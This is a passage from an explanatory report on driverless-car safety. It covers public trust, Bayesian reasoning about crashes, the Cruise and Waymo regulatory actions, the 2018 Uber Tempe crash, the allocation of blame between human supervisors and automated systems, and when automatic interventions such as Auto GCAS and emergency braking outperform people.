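In the survey studies Rafe and Das review, trust is usually the best predictor of whether people accept driverless cars. But many of those studies also measure acceptance by survey, asking people what they intend to do.

In *Does Trust Even Matter?* (2025), Fink, Brown and colleagues surveyed 444 people and sorted them into high, moderate and low trust in driverless cars. Later, 72 of them came to a laboratory and chose between a ride in a driverless car and one with a human driver. Whatever their stated trust, 97% chose the driverless car.

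Trust may still matter despite this result. People who visit a laboratory presumably assume that the researchers will keep them safe, and many would be curious to try something new once. Choosing a robotaxi for a daily commute, or for a child, is a more serious decision. But the result is a good reason not to treat the AAA polls as forecasts. A service can also grow quickly among the minority who like it, as Waymo's has.

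### Is a strong reaction irrational?

A single crash can justify a large change of mind. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that a new fleet of driverless cars crashes once per billion miles, and a 10% chance that it crashes once per 10 million miles (the figures are invented). The fleet then has a crash within its first 10 million miles.

At the worse rate, the probability of at least one crash by then is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%. At the better rate it is 1 − e^(−0.01), or about 1%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the worse rate is the true one is now:

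(0.1 × 0.632) / (0.1 × 0.632 + 0.9 × 0.00995) ≈ 88%

The crash has raised the probability of the worse rate from 10% to 88%, and the observer should now expect about eight times as many crashes per mile as before. If the fleet had covered the same 10 million miles without a crash, that probability would have fallen only from 10% to 4%.

It is also possible to work out how many miles without a crash would cancel out one crash. A crash is 100 times as likely on any given mile at the worse rate, while each mile without one is very slight evidence for the better rate. The two balance after:

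ln(100) / (1/10,000,000 − 1/1,000,000,000) ≈ 47 million miles

For this observer, then, one failure really should outweigh tens of millions of uneventful miles.

The same crash should be judged differently when it is the only one in a long record. Over 270 million miles, the worse rate would produce 27 crashes on average, and the probability of seeing only one would be about 5 in 100 billion, compared with about 21% at the better rate. An observer who knew this record could almost rule out the worse rate, and would be wrong to react as they did to a crash in the first 10 million miles.

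Whether alarm is reasonable therefore depends on how far robotaxis have driven, which a news story about a crash may not mention. Someone who assumes that only a few are on the road will think they are much more dangerous than someone who knows the mileage will, even if both reason well.

The calculation also treats all crashes as alike and considers only two possible rates, although a real crash provides more information than that. Cruise's recall covered its other cars too, because they ran the same software and could have made the same mistake. One human driver's recklessness is little evidence about the driver in the next car. It therefore makes sense to judge a fleet by one of its cars, but less sense to judge another company's fleet that way. People may not make that distinction. In the 2023 Cardiff experiment, trust in a particular machine after an incident was closely related to how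 much people had trusted driverless cars in general beforehand, while trust in a human driver was only weakly related to their general trust in human drivers.

### Trusting a run of successes

People can also make the opposite mistake and trust a machine too much because nothing has gone wrong yet, as in automation complacency. A regular robotaxi customer could do the same after 100 safe rides of five miles each. Even at the worse crash rate in the example, the chance of a crash over those 500 miles is only 1 in 20,000, so a safe record was almost certain either way. The rides should reduce a 10% suspicion that the car has the worse rate to about 9.9996%. They are good evidence of whether the car brakes smoothly or finds the right address, but almost no evidence of how often it crashes.

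Near-misses can mislead in the same way. In the Cardiff experiments on discretion, people blamed the driver or machine much less when a manoeuvre ended in a near-miss than when the same manoeuvre ended in a collision. After legal manoeuvres, blame averaged 2.2 out of 10 for a near-miss and 3.9 for a collision. General trust in driverless cars rose significantly among people who read nine near-misses. This was partly reasonable, because each story explained that the outcome would have been worse if the car had not acted. Real near-misses come without that explanation, and a car that avoids a collision by luck may look the same as one that avoids it by skill. Near-misses are also far more common than crashes, so an operator who counts them as successes ignores the most plentiful evidence of what could go wrong.

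Some people may be willing to risk their safety on this kind of trust. About one in five adults in the 2026 survey said they would be more willing to cross the street in front of a driverless car than in front of a human driver, and people who had ridden in one were roughly three times as likely to say so. The driverless car may be more likely to notice them, but with the brakes in the earlier fog example, it would still need about 22 metres to stop from 30 mph, however reliable it had been in the past.

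## How have visible failures changed the rules in aviation and on the road?

A failure can change the rules only if the people who write them find out about it. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

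### How a failure becomes public knowledge

In 1976 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting system for near misses like United's. Pilots, controllers and others send accounts of what went wrong to NASA, which removes the names. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. People have filed more than two million reports. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports about a problem doesn't show how common it is, but even one report can alert the FAA to a misleading chart.

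After an aircraft accident, a body separate from the regulator, such as the NTSB in the United States, takes the flight recorders and investigates. The manufacturer and the airline assist the investigators but do not write the findings. International rules call for a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within a year if possible. The regulator can then order every operator of an aircraft type to inspect it, modify it or stop flying it.

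The public depends much more on the companies for information about driverless cars. The NTSB investigates a few cases, including the one involving the school bus in Austin, and companies must report crashes to NHTSA and file recalls for safety defects. Companies reported 927 crashes in 12 months, according to a paper from the California State Assembly. That number is hard to interpret without mileage figures, which only Waymo volunteers. Driverless cars have no equivalent of the confidential reporting system for pilots, so outsiders may hear of a near miss only because a passenger or another driver filmed it.

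Successes are less visible than failures in both fields. Airlines analyse recorder data from ordinary flights and share some of it with regulators, but passengers never see it. Anyone can still look up the number of flights and calculate an accident rate. A robotaxi company records every trip in detail and chooses what to publish. Even Waymo's figures cover crashes but leave out dangerous driving that didn't lead to one.

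### Twenty months without the 737 MAX

Aviation's safety system did not prevent the second 737 MAX crash. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 after MCAS, the software that lowered the aircraft's nose, acted on a false sensor reading. Nine days later, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual. Its analysts then estimated that without a design fix, about 15 more aircraft might crash over the life of the fleet, or one every two or three years. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The public learned of the estimate only at a congressional hearing a year later, after the second crash, of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302.

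China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the Ethiopian Airlines crash, and most other countries soon followed. The FAA was among the last, on 13 March. It lifted its order on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. European regulators waited until January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023.

Besides the change to MCAS, the FAA required Boeing to separate some of the wiring to the stabiliser and correct a warning that should have alerted pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings. Airlines had to test the sensors on each stored aircraft and fly it without passengers before using it again. Pilots had to train in a simulator, which Boeing had worked to avoid because it would have made the aircraft more expensive for airlines to adopt. The FAA also published the proposed changes for public comment before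 it decided.

Congress also changed the certification rules in December 2020. The new law required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about flight controls to the FAA, and required the FAA to review its assumptions about how quickly pilots respond to a failure.

There is little good evidence about whether passengers avoided the aircraft afterwards. Many travellers polled during the grounding were reluctant to fly on it. But it returned during the pandemic, when few people were flying anyway, so bookings from those months are weak evidence either way. Later figures suggest that most passengers either accepted the aircraft or did not check what they were flying on. Ryanair had well over 100 of them by March 2024 and filled 94% of its seats in the preceding year, although that figure covers its whole fleet.

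The worry returned in January 2024, when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day, and airlines inspected them before flying them again about three weeks later. The travel site Kayak reported that use of its filter for excluding the 737 MAX rose about 15-fold. That increase doesn't show how many travelers changed their bookings, and a 15-fold rise in a rarely used filter could still involve few people.

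### Cruise loses its permits, and China stops issuing them

In October 2023, three weeks after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's permits to run driverless cars. The DMV objected to the cars, and also said that Cruise had shown officials video of the collision but not of the pull-over that followed. Cruise disputed this. It hired lawyers to investigate, and they concluded that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators but had connection problems, and that staff had not pointed out the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal regulators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

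Cruise held the video and had an interest in how regulators saw it. An airline has less control over the evidence because investigators take the recorders.

Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide within days and never resumed them. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the cost of expanding. The crash and the lost permits must have made that decision easier, but Cruise had also been losing a lot of money.

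The reported response to the Wuhan outage was broader. Regulators in mainland China stopped approving new autonomous-driving pilots nationwide, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*, and the share prices of Chinese robotaxi companies fell. It is unclear whether the halt is still in force. Apollo Go has resumed service in parts of Wuhan, but it was already operating there, so its return does not show that other applicants can get new licences.

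A national halt makes sense if regulators think other companies' cars could fail in the same way. Otherwise it penalises companies for a fault they may not have. The cause of the outage is still undisclosed, so outsiders cannot tell whether other companies' cars have the same fault.

### Waymo's second year on the freeway

Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025. The table lists the known incidents that led to its two pauses in 2026.

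| Date in 2026 | Incident | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned freeway work zones | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it handled closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | Paused freeway driving the next day and later recalled 3,871 vehicles |
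| 1 October to 6 November | Eight cars entered closed freeway lanes | Updated its software on 6 November |
| 6 November | One car tried to get around police vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco | Paused freeway rides nationwide after California's order |
| 9 November | Three more cars entered lanes closed with cones | Recalled 4,488 vehicles on 19 November |

Waymo describes the spring incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In May, the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, reports that one passenger posted that the car had gone through cones, swerved around trucks and left the police behind, and that he had felt "utterly helpless".

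Waymo designed its June update to help its cars recognise construction zones more reliably, give them higher priority and slow down when they might be in one. The company also made more remote assistance available to cars that entered a zone. It told NHTSA that it had begun to resume freeway driving on 25 June, but freeway rides seem to have returned for most passengers in late July.

The autumn figures come from the November recall described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The eight incidents presumably include three cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo intended its 6 November update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three more cars drove into such lanes.

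On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesman said the November incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions. The order was narrower than the one against Cruise, since Waymo could still carry passengers on other streets.

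To return to California freeways, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are supposed to handle, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV will then decide whether to let them return. It has set no timetable, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

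Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. It filed two recalls on 19 November. The first covers closed freeway lanes, and at the end of the month Waymo's only remedy was still to keep its cars off freeways. The second covers intersections where a person is directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the second recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions and something then blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating its cars for that problem on 6 November.

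At the start of December 2026, Waymo was still giving more than half a million rides a week on surface streets. It was also testing on freeways outside the ban, where the failures had led it to put trained specialists back behind the wheel as supervisors.

### Did California react to a video or to a fault?

The order may suggest that regulators punish failures that the public can see. The Associated Press reports in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) that a video of the car trying to pass the police circulated widely in the same week that the DMV acted. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn closures, and its overall record is very good. It has had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers would have had, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

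Crashes in American work zones have recently killed roughly 900 people a year, and human drivers almost certainly caused nearly all of those crashes. If the order sends passengers to ordinary taxis, some could be hurt in crashes that a Waymo would have avoided. The DMV has not published an estimate of that harm.

The other reading is that Waymo has a fault that it doesn't know how to fix and that doesn't show up in crash averages. Its published safety comparison leaves out freeways, and even if it included them, driving past workers at speed without hitting anyone would not count as a crash.

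Eleven entries without a collision are also weak evidence that such entries are safe. If the chance of a collision were 24% each time, there would still be a 5% chance of getting through 11 in a row:

(1 − 0.24)¹¹ ≈ 0.05

The true risk is probably far below 24%, but this record cannot show that. Even 11 may overstate the evidence, because several cars often entered the same area on the same day. Five did so in Phoenix on 19 April, seven in the Bay Area on 18 May, and three at a time in November. Cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same badly marked closure. This clustering suggests a common cause, although Waymo has called the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

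The main evidence was the count of closed-lane entries, which came from Waymo's own records rather than the video. The public would probably never have heard of most of these entries without the recalls. The DMV gave the work zones, not the police video, as its main reason for the order. The video may have affected the timing or made the decision easier, but the DMV had grounds for the order without it.

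Waymo's trouble with school buses is another reason to doubt its fixes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a Waymo car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus in September 2025, then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo updated its software that November. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents now known to NHTSA happened after the update. NHTSA is examining whether the remedy was adequate. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta recorded six.

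However, St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. If the violations also stopped, a later fix may have worked where the first did not. A later fix could also solve the freeway problem.

The evidence so far better supports the second interpretation, at least as a reason for taking the cars off freeways. The cars entered closed lanes after both the June and November updates, although the updates may still have helped.

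### What evidence would settle it?

The most useful missing number is how many freeway closures the cars encountered. Waymo listed 13 cases of cars entering closures in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. If the cars encountered equally many closures in both periods, the share they entered fell by only about 15%, which would suggest that the June update did very little. If they encountered three times as many in the autumn because the service had grown, the share fell by about 70%, which would suggest that the update helped a lot but not enough.

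If the autumn entries had the same cause as those in May, the June remedy failed. If they had a different cause, the remedy may have worked, but Waymo would have to explain why its testing missed the second fault. Figures on how often human drivers enter closed lanes would show whether California is holding Waymo to a stricter standard, but nobody seems to have collected them, and crash records would miss almost all of those cases.

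The rule of three gives a rough estimate of how much testing the next fix needs. Suppose the cars had been entering one closure in 1,000 (an invented figure). They would have to pass 3,000 closures without entering one to show with 95% confidence that the new rate was lower, and 30,000 to show a tenfold improvement. Ten cars passing the same set of cones should count as roughly one test. Simulation and closed-course trials could supply many of the tests, particularly if the DMV chose layouts that Waymo had not seen.

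Waymo could collect this evidence with its specialists on board before asking to carry passengers again, but the public could judge it only if somebody published it. The FAA published such evidence for the changes to the 737 MAX, but the DMV has not announced plans to do the same for Waymo.

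## Is the human there to prevent accidents or to take the blame?

A supervisor who had little chance of preventing an accident may still be the first person blamed for it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this role after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and its designers.

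One of Elish's examples is the reactor accident at Three Mile Island. The operators made it worse by shutting off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed it mainly on human error.

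Certification can also push blame onto pilots. According to Elish, an autopilot meets its standard as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the crew then loses control, as on Air France 447, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilots can be said to have failed.

Elish does not think this happens after every accident. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of knowing about the fault, and by the time the story came out, inquiries had found the manufacturer responsible.

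Whether blame is misplaced depends on how much control the person had. The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a good test case because investigators could reconstruct it almost to the tenth of a second.

### What the car and the safety driver did

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, and its only occupant was a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

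| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down towards the centre console |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle", then settles on "bicycle" | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Switches back to "other" and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
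| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the driver takes the wheel | Starts to steer left |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The company added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software did not brake hard to reduce the impact.

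Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

That left the safety driver, Vasquez, to prevent the crash. The software gave her no warning during the second it delayed braking, and the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg when the alert came. Drivers take nearly three seconds on average to take over, so Vasquez could have prevented the crash only by watching the road the whole time.

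The NTSB found that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put her phone, and that she looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But her lawyers said that she was reading work messages on a company phone and that the show was playing on another phone on the passenger seat, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*.

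### What Uber did, and who was prosecuted

The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew in each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It filmed its drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. In the year before the crash, Uber made few checks, usually after someone reported a problem, and found 18 drivers breaking the phone rule. It retrained nine and dismissed nine.

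Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects individual errors, from systemic oversight, in which people look for patterns and redesign the system. Uber had real-time oversight but very little systemic oversight. Eighteen drivers were on their phones, which should have led the company to suspect a problem with the job as well as with the drivers.

Polk (2019), an Arizona prosecutor, wrote in March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but did not explain why. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme.

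The Tempe crash only partly fits Elish's idea. Vasquez could have prevented the death and neglected the task she was there to do, so some of the blame was hers. But Uber had removed or weakened several other safeguards, and only Vasquez was prosecuted. Uber's later changes, none of which Vasquez could have made, show how much control the company had. It put a second person back in the car, installed cameras that immediately alert an inattentive driver, turned Volvo's braking back on and ended the one-second delay. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, newer software began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact.

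### How people divide blame when both fail

In the Cardiff experiments, people often blamed a machine more than a human driver, but the pattern seems to reverse when the two share the driving and both make a mistake. Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) asked people to rate, on a scale up to 100, how much each party was to blame for fictional crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each shared car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a human or a machine.

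In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver swerved into the pedestrian. People blamed the second driver for the mistake, and it made little difference whether that driver was the human or the machine. In other stories, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene. Both were at fault, and people blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine. This result held in two studies with 1,168 participants in total.

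A human backup also reduced the blame on the car and its maker, from 76 points when a fully automated car killed the pedestrian by itself to 60 when a human supervisor had also failed to act. The machine made the same error in both cases. Some reduction is reasonable because a second party could have prevented the death, but that does not explain why the human should receive the larger share.

The size of the effect is uncertain, as the gap between human and machine ranged from about 3 to 11 points in three later studies. The participants were also reacting to short stories, whereas a jury hears weeks of evidence about what the company knew. Awad and colleagues still worried that juries would be too lenient towards faulty automation, and suggested that national safety rules might be needed instead.

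### Three legal answers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

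These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation moved their start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). For high-risk AI inside regulated products, the date is August 2028. The duties themselves did not change. Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time. Article 14 will have little direct effect on cars and airliners, which the EU regulates mainly through separate vehicle and aviation laws.

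Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 shifts responsibility away from the person in the driver's seat. While an authorised car drives itself, that person is a "user-in-charge" and cannot be guilty of an offence that results from the way the car drives. If the car asks the person to take over, this protection lasts until the end of a set transition period. The company that obtained the authorisation answers to the regulator for the car's driving. Under an earlier law, an injured person can claim from the car's insurer without first proving who was at fault, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The government has planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

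The Act protects people from blame for failing to watch a car only if the car is good enough that nobody needs to watch it. A car does not count as driving itself if someone has to monitor it in order to intervene immediately. Vasquez had that job, so the Act would have treated her as a driver.

The United States has left much of the question to prosecutors and juries, particularly for Level 2 systems, where the human is still the driver. In 2022 California prosecutors charged a man whose Tesla had run a red light on Autopilot and killed two people, and he later received probation. LAist describes the case as probably the first felony case of its kind. In a 2023 civil case, a California jury cleared Tesla over another fatal crash.

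A federal jury in Miami reached a different result in August 2025. A driver using Autopilot had bent down to look for a dropped phone, and his car went through a junction and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked vehicle. The jury put 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

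The split matches what Awad and colleagues would predict, since the human received twice as much blame as the company. But the punitive damages do not look lenient, so jurors can evidently hold a driver mainly responsible and still want to punish the manufacturer.

### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that requiring a human supervisor can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared what 41 such policies require of people with the evidence on what people can do. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. The policies then legitimise faulty systems, because an agency can answer any criticism of its algorithm by saying that a human makes the final decision.

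Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that people can oversee it as proposed, before adopting it. The public could then review the plan.

Uber's rules let a safety driver work for up to four and a half hours before a compulsory break, but attention in laboratory tasks often declines within the first half hour. Under Green's test, Uber would have struggled to show that one person could watch a mostly reliable car for that long. Green's conclusion is harder to apply to airliners, because there is good evidence that a second pilot can take over when the first falls ill. His test would probably allow two-pilot crews to continue, which is a point in the test's favour.

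### The case for someone who answers

One good reason to name a responsible person is that people take more care when they will have to answer for the result. But this only works if the person can change the result, and the company can often do that more easily than the supervisor.

Suppose a camera system that alerts inattentive drivers costs a carmaker $2 million a year and prevents crashes that would cause $5 million in losses (both figures are invented). If the carmaker pays for all the losses, it will buy the cameras. If courts put 67% of the losses on drivers, as in Miami, the cameras save the carmaker only:

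0.33 × $5 million = $1.65 million

If the supervisor takes the blame for an accident, the company may find it cheaper to leave out safety measures. Punitive damages can correct this, but they are hard to predict. Blaming the supervisor may therefore make the supervisor more careful but the company less careful.

Responsibility can also give a person the standing to refuse. The American rule that makes an airline captain directly responsible for the aircraft also makes the captain "the final authority" on its operation. A captain who distrusts a sensor can decline to take off, even if the delay costs the airline money. Someone with no responsibility for the aircraft would find it harder to refuse.

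Finally, victims need someone who can explain what happened, apologise, pay compensation or face punishment. Elish agrees that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because society cannot hold a machine to account in the same way. But she objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and leaves out the designers and managers. The executive who decided to take the second driver out of the car could just as well answer for a crash.

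*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 reported AI failures and found that accountability was no better when the responsible parties could be identified. Many incidents involving large technology companies drew few or no formal responses. The cases come from news reports, so they are not representative, but they suggest that identifying who is responsible does little unless a court or regulator can compel them to respond.

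### When is it fair to hold a supervisor responsible?

A supervisor needs enough time to understand a failure and act on it. Vasquez had a few seconds if she was watching the road and a fifth of a second if she waited for the alarm. Employers can also reduce that time by judging staff on speed, as Waymo partly does with its remote agents.

A human supervisor needs **information** about what the machine is doing as well as what is happening outside. The Lion Air crew lacked information about the machine because they had never heard of MCAS. Uber's software detected an emergency one second before it sounded an alert.

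**Authority** means being able to stop the machine without asking permission or fearing punishment for a false alarm. Vasquez could brake whenever she liked. A safety driver also needs to be able to object to the conditions of the job, such as working alone, and it is less clear that Vasquez could have done that without being punished.

Training has to cover the machine's likely failures. Uber did fairly well on this. Its three-week course taught drivers about the software's limitations and had them practise on a closed track with motorised dummies that moved into the road.

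Vasquez therefore had the training and the authority to stop the car, and enough time if she stayed alert. But Uber gave her a job that people cannot reliably do alone for hours. That would excuse a driver who had put the phone away, looked at the road for three hours and then missed a pedestrian in the dark, though it does not excuse choosing to stream a television show. A court might find it hard to tell those two drivers apart without a recording from the company's camera.

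## When is a system safer without the human?

Supervisors can cause accidents as well as prevent them. The operators at Three Mile Island shut off pumps that the reactor needed, and a remote agent in Michigan told a Waymo that a school bus had no active signals when it did. A supervisor reduces accidents only if:

rate of machine failures × chance that the supervisor rescues one > rate of accidents the supervisor causes

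Here, "failure" means a failure that would cause an accident if nobody stepped in. The table shows this break-even condition for two machines, using invented figures.

| | Good machine | Much better machine |
|---|---|---|
| Machine failures | 1 per million hours | 1 per 100 million hours |
| Share that the supervisor rescues | 80% | 50% |
| Accidents prevented per 100 million hours | 80 | 0.5 |
| Accidents the supervisor causes per 100 million hours | 10 | 10 |

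The supervisor prevents eight accidents for each one they cause with the good machine, but causes 20 for each one they prevent with the much better machine. Removing the supervisor from the much better machine would cut accidents from 10.5 per 100 million hours to one. The rescue rate is lower in the second column because people tend to miss more failures as failures become rarer, but even a supervisor who rescued every failure would cause ten accidents for the one they prevented.

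The rate of accidents that people cause may change as the machine improves. When the machine seldom needs help, people have fewer chances to intervene wrongly, but they also get less practice. Designers can also reduce the rate, for instance by letting the software reject a remote agent's advice, which may be better than removing the agent.

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a more general test for choosing between a person and a machine to detect failures. It uses the probability that each will miss a failure or raise a false alarm, how likely a failure is, and the benefits and harms of right and wrong decisions.

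### What if the loss is very large?

If every accident costs $50 million, the good machine's supervisor prevents $40 of losses an hour and causes $5, a net benefit of $35. That is slightly less than the cost of a supervisor who is paid $40 an hour to watch one vehicle. If each accident costs $1 billion, as the loss of an airliner might, the net benefit is $700 an hour, far more than the supervisor costs.

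With the much better machine, raising the cost of every accident only makes the supervisor look worse, because they cause more accidents than they prevent. The answer changes if the failures they prevent are far more serious than the accidents they cause. Suppose that a machine failure disables a whole fleet and costs $20 billion, while a supervisor's mistake still costs $50 million:

losses prevented: 1/100,000,000 × 0.5 × $20 billion = $100 an hour

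losses caused: 1/10,000,000 × $50 million = $5 an hour

This supervisor still causes 20 accidents for each one they prevent, but is worth $95 an hour. The result depends heavily on the failure rate, which nobody can measure in advance because, by the rule of three, confirming it would take 300 million failure-free hours. If the true rate were one per billion hours, the supervisor would prevent only $10 of losses an hour and would not be worth the wage.

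### A jet that overrules its pilot

Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes how a student pilot passed out in an F-16 during a turn of more than 8 g. The jet fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet and was less than four seconds from impact when it automatically rolled upright and climbed.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, had taken control. It first warns the pilot of an impending crash. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and then returns control. Its requirements, in order of priority, are to do no harm, to avoid interfering with the pilot and to prevent collisions. That order should keep the number of accidents it causes very low. In tests that ended in 2010, it made 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, although by the rule of three that record is compatible with a failure rate as high as about one in 560.

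Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. For comparison, Fabara (2012) reports that between 1992 and 2004, US Air Force pilots flew working F-16s into the ground in 34 accidents, with 24 deaths. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel will soon fit the system to its own F-16s.

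When the Air Force asked Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, to review the programme in 2003, he found an earlier study unusable because it gave accidents without flying hours. After adding the hours, he concluded that most deaths in fighters happened because the pilot reacted too late or was incapacitated. Lockheed Martin similarly does not compare its count of saves with flying hours, needless pull-ups or ground collisions that the system failed to prevent. Still, an unconscious pilot four seconds from the ground has almost no chance of recovering unaided, so the system needs only a modest success rate to do better.

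### Brakes that do not wait for the driver

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not braked hard enough. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) summarises a study by carmakers and the US government that covered 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes. According to WardsAuto, cars with the system had 49% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead, and newer models had as much as 52% fewer.

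The systems helped people outside cars much less. Versions that also detect pedestrians reduced crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other non-motorists by only 9%. Much of the difference probably arises because a vehicle ahead in the same lane is large and moves predictably, while a pedestrian may step out from the side in the dark. The study did not determine whether the brakes had activated in any given crash, so these figures show how equipped cars performed on average.

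A system that brakes for no reason can cause a crash. Uber delayed emergency braking in the test car that killed Elaine Herzberg because it feared false alarms. The benefit of automatic braking therefore depends on how clearly the system can recognise danger.

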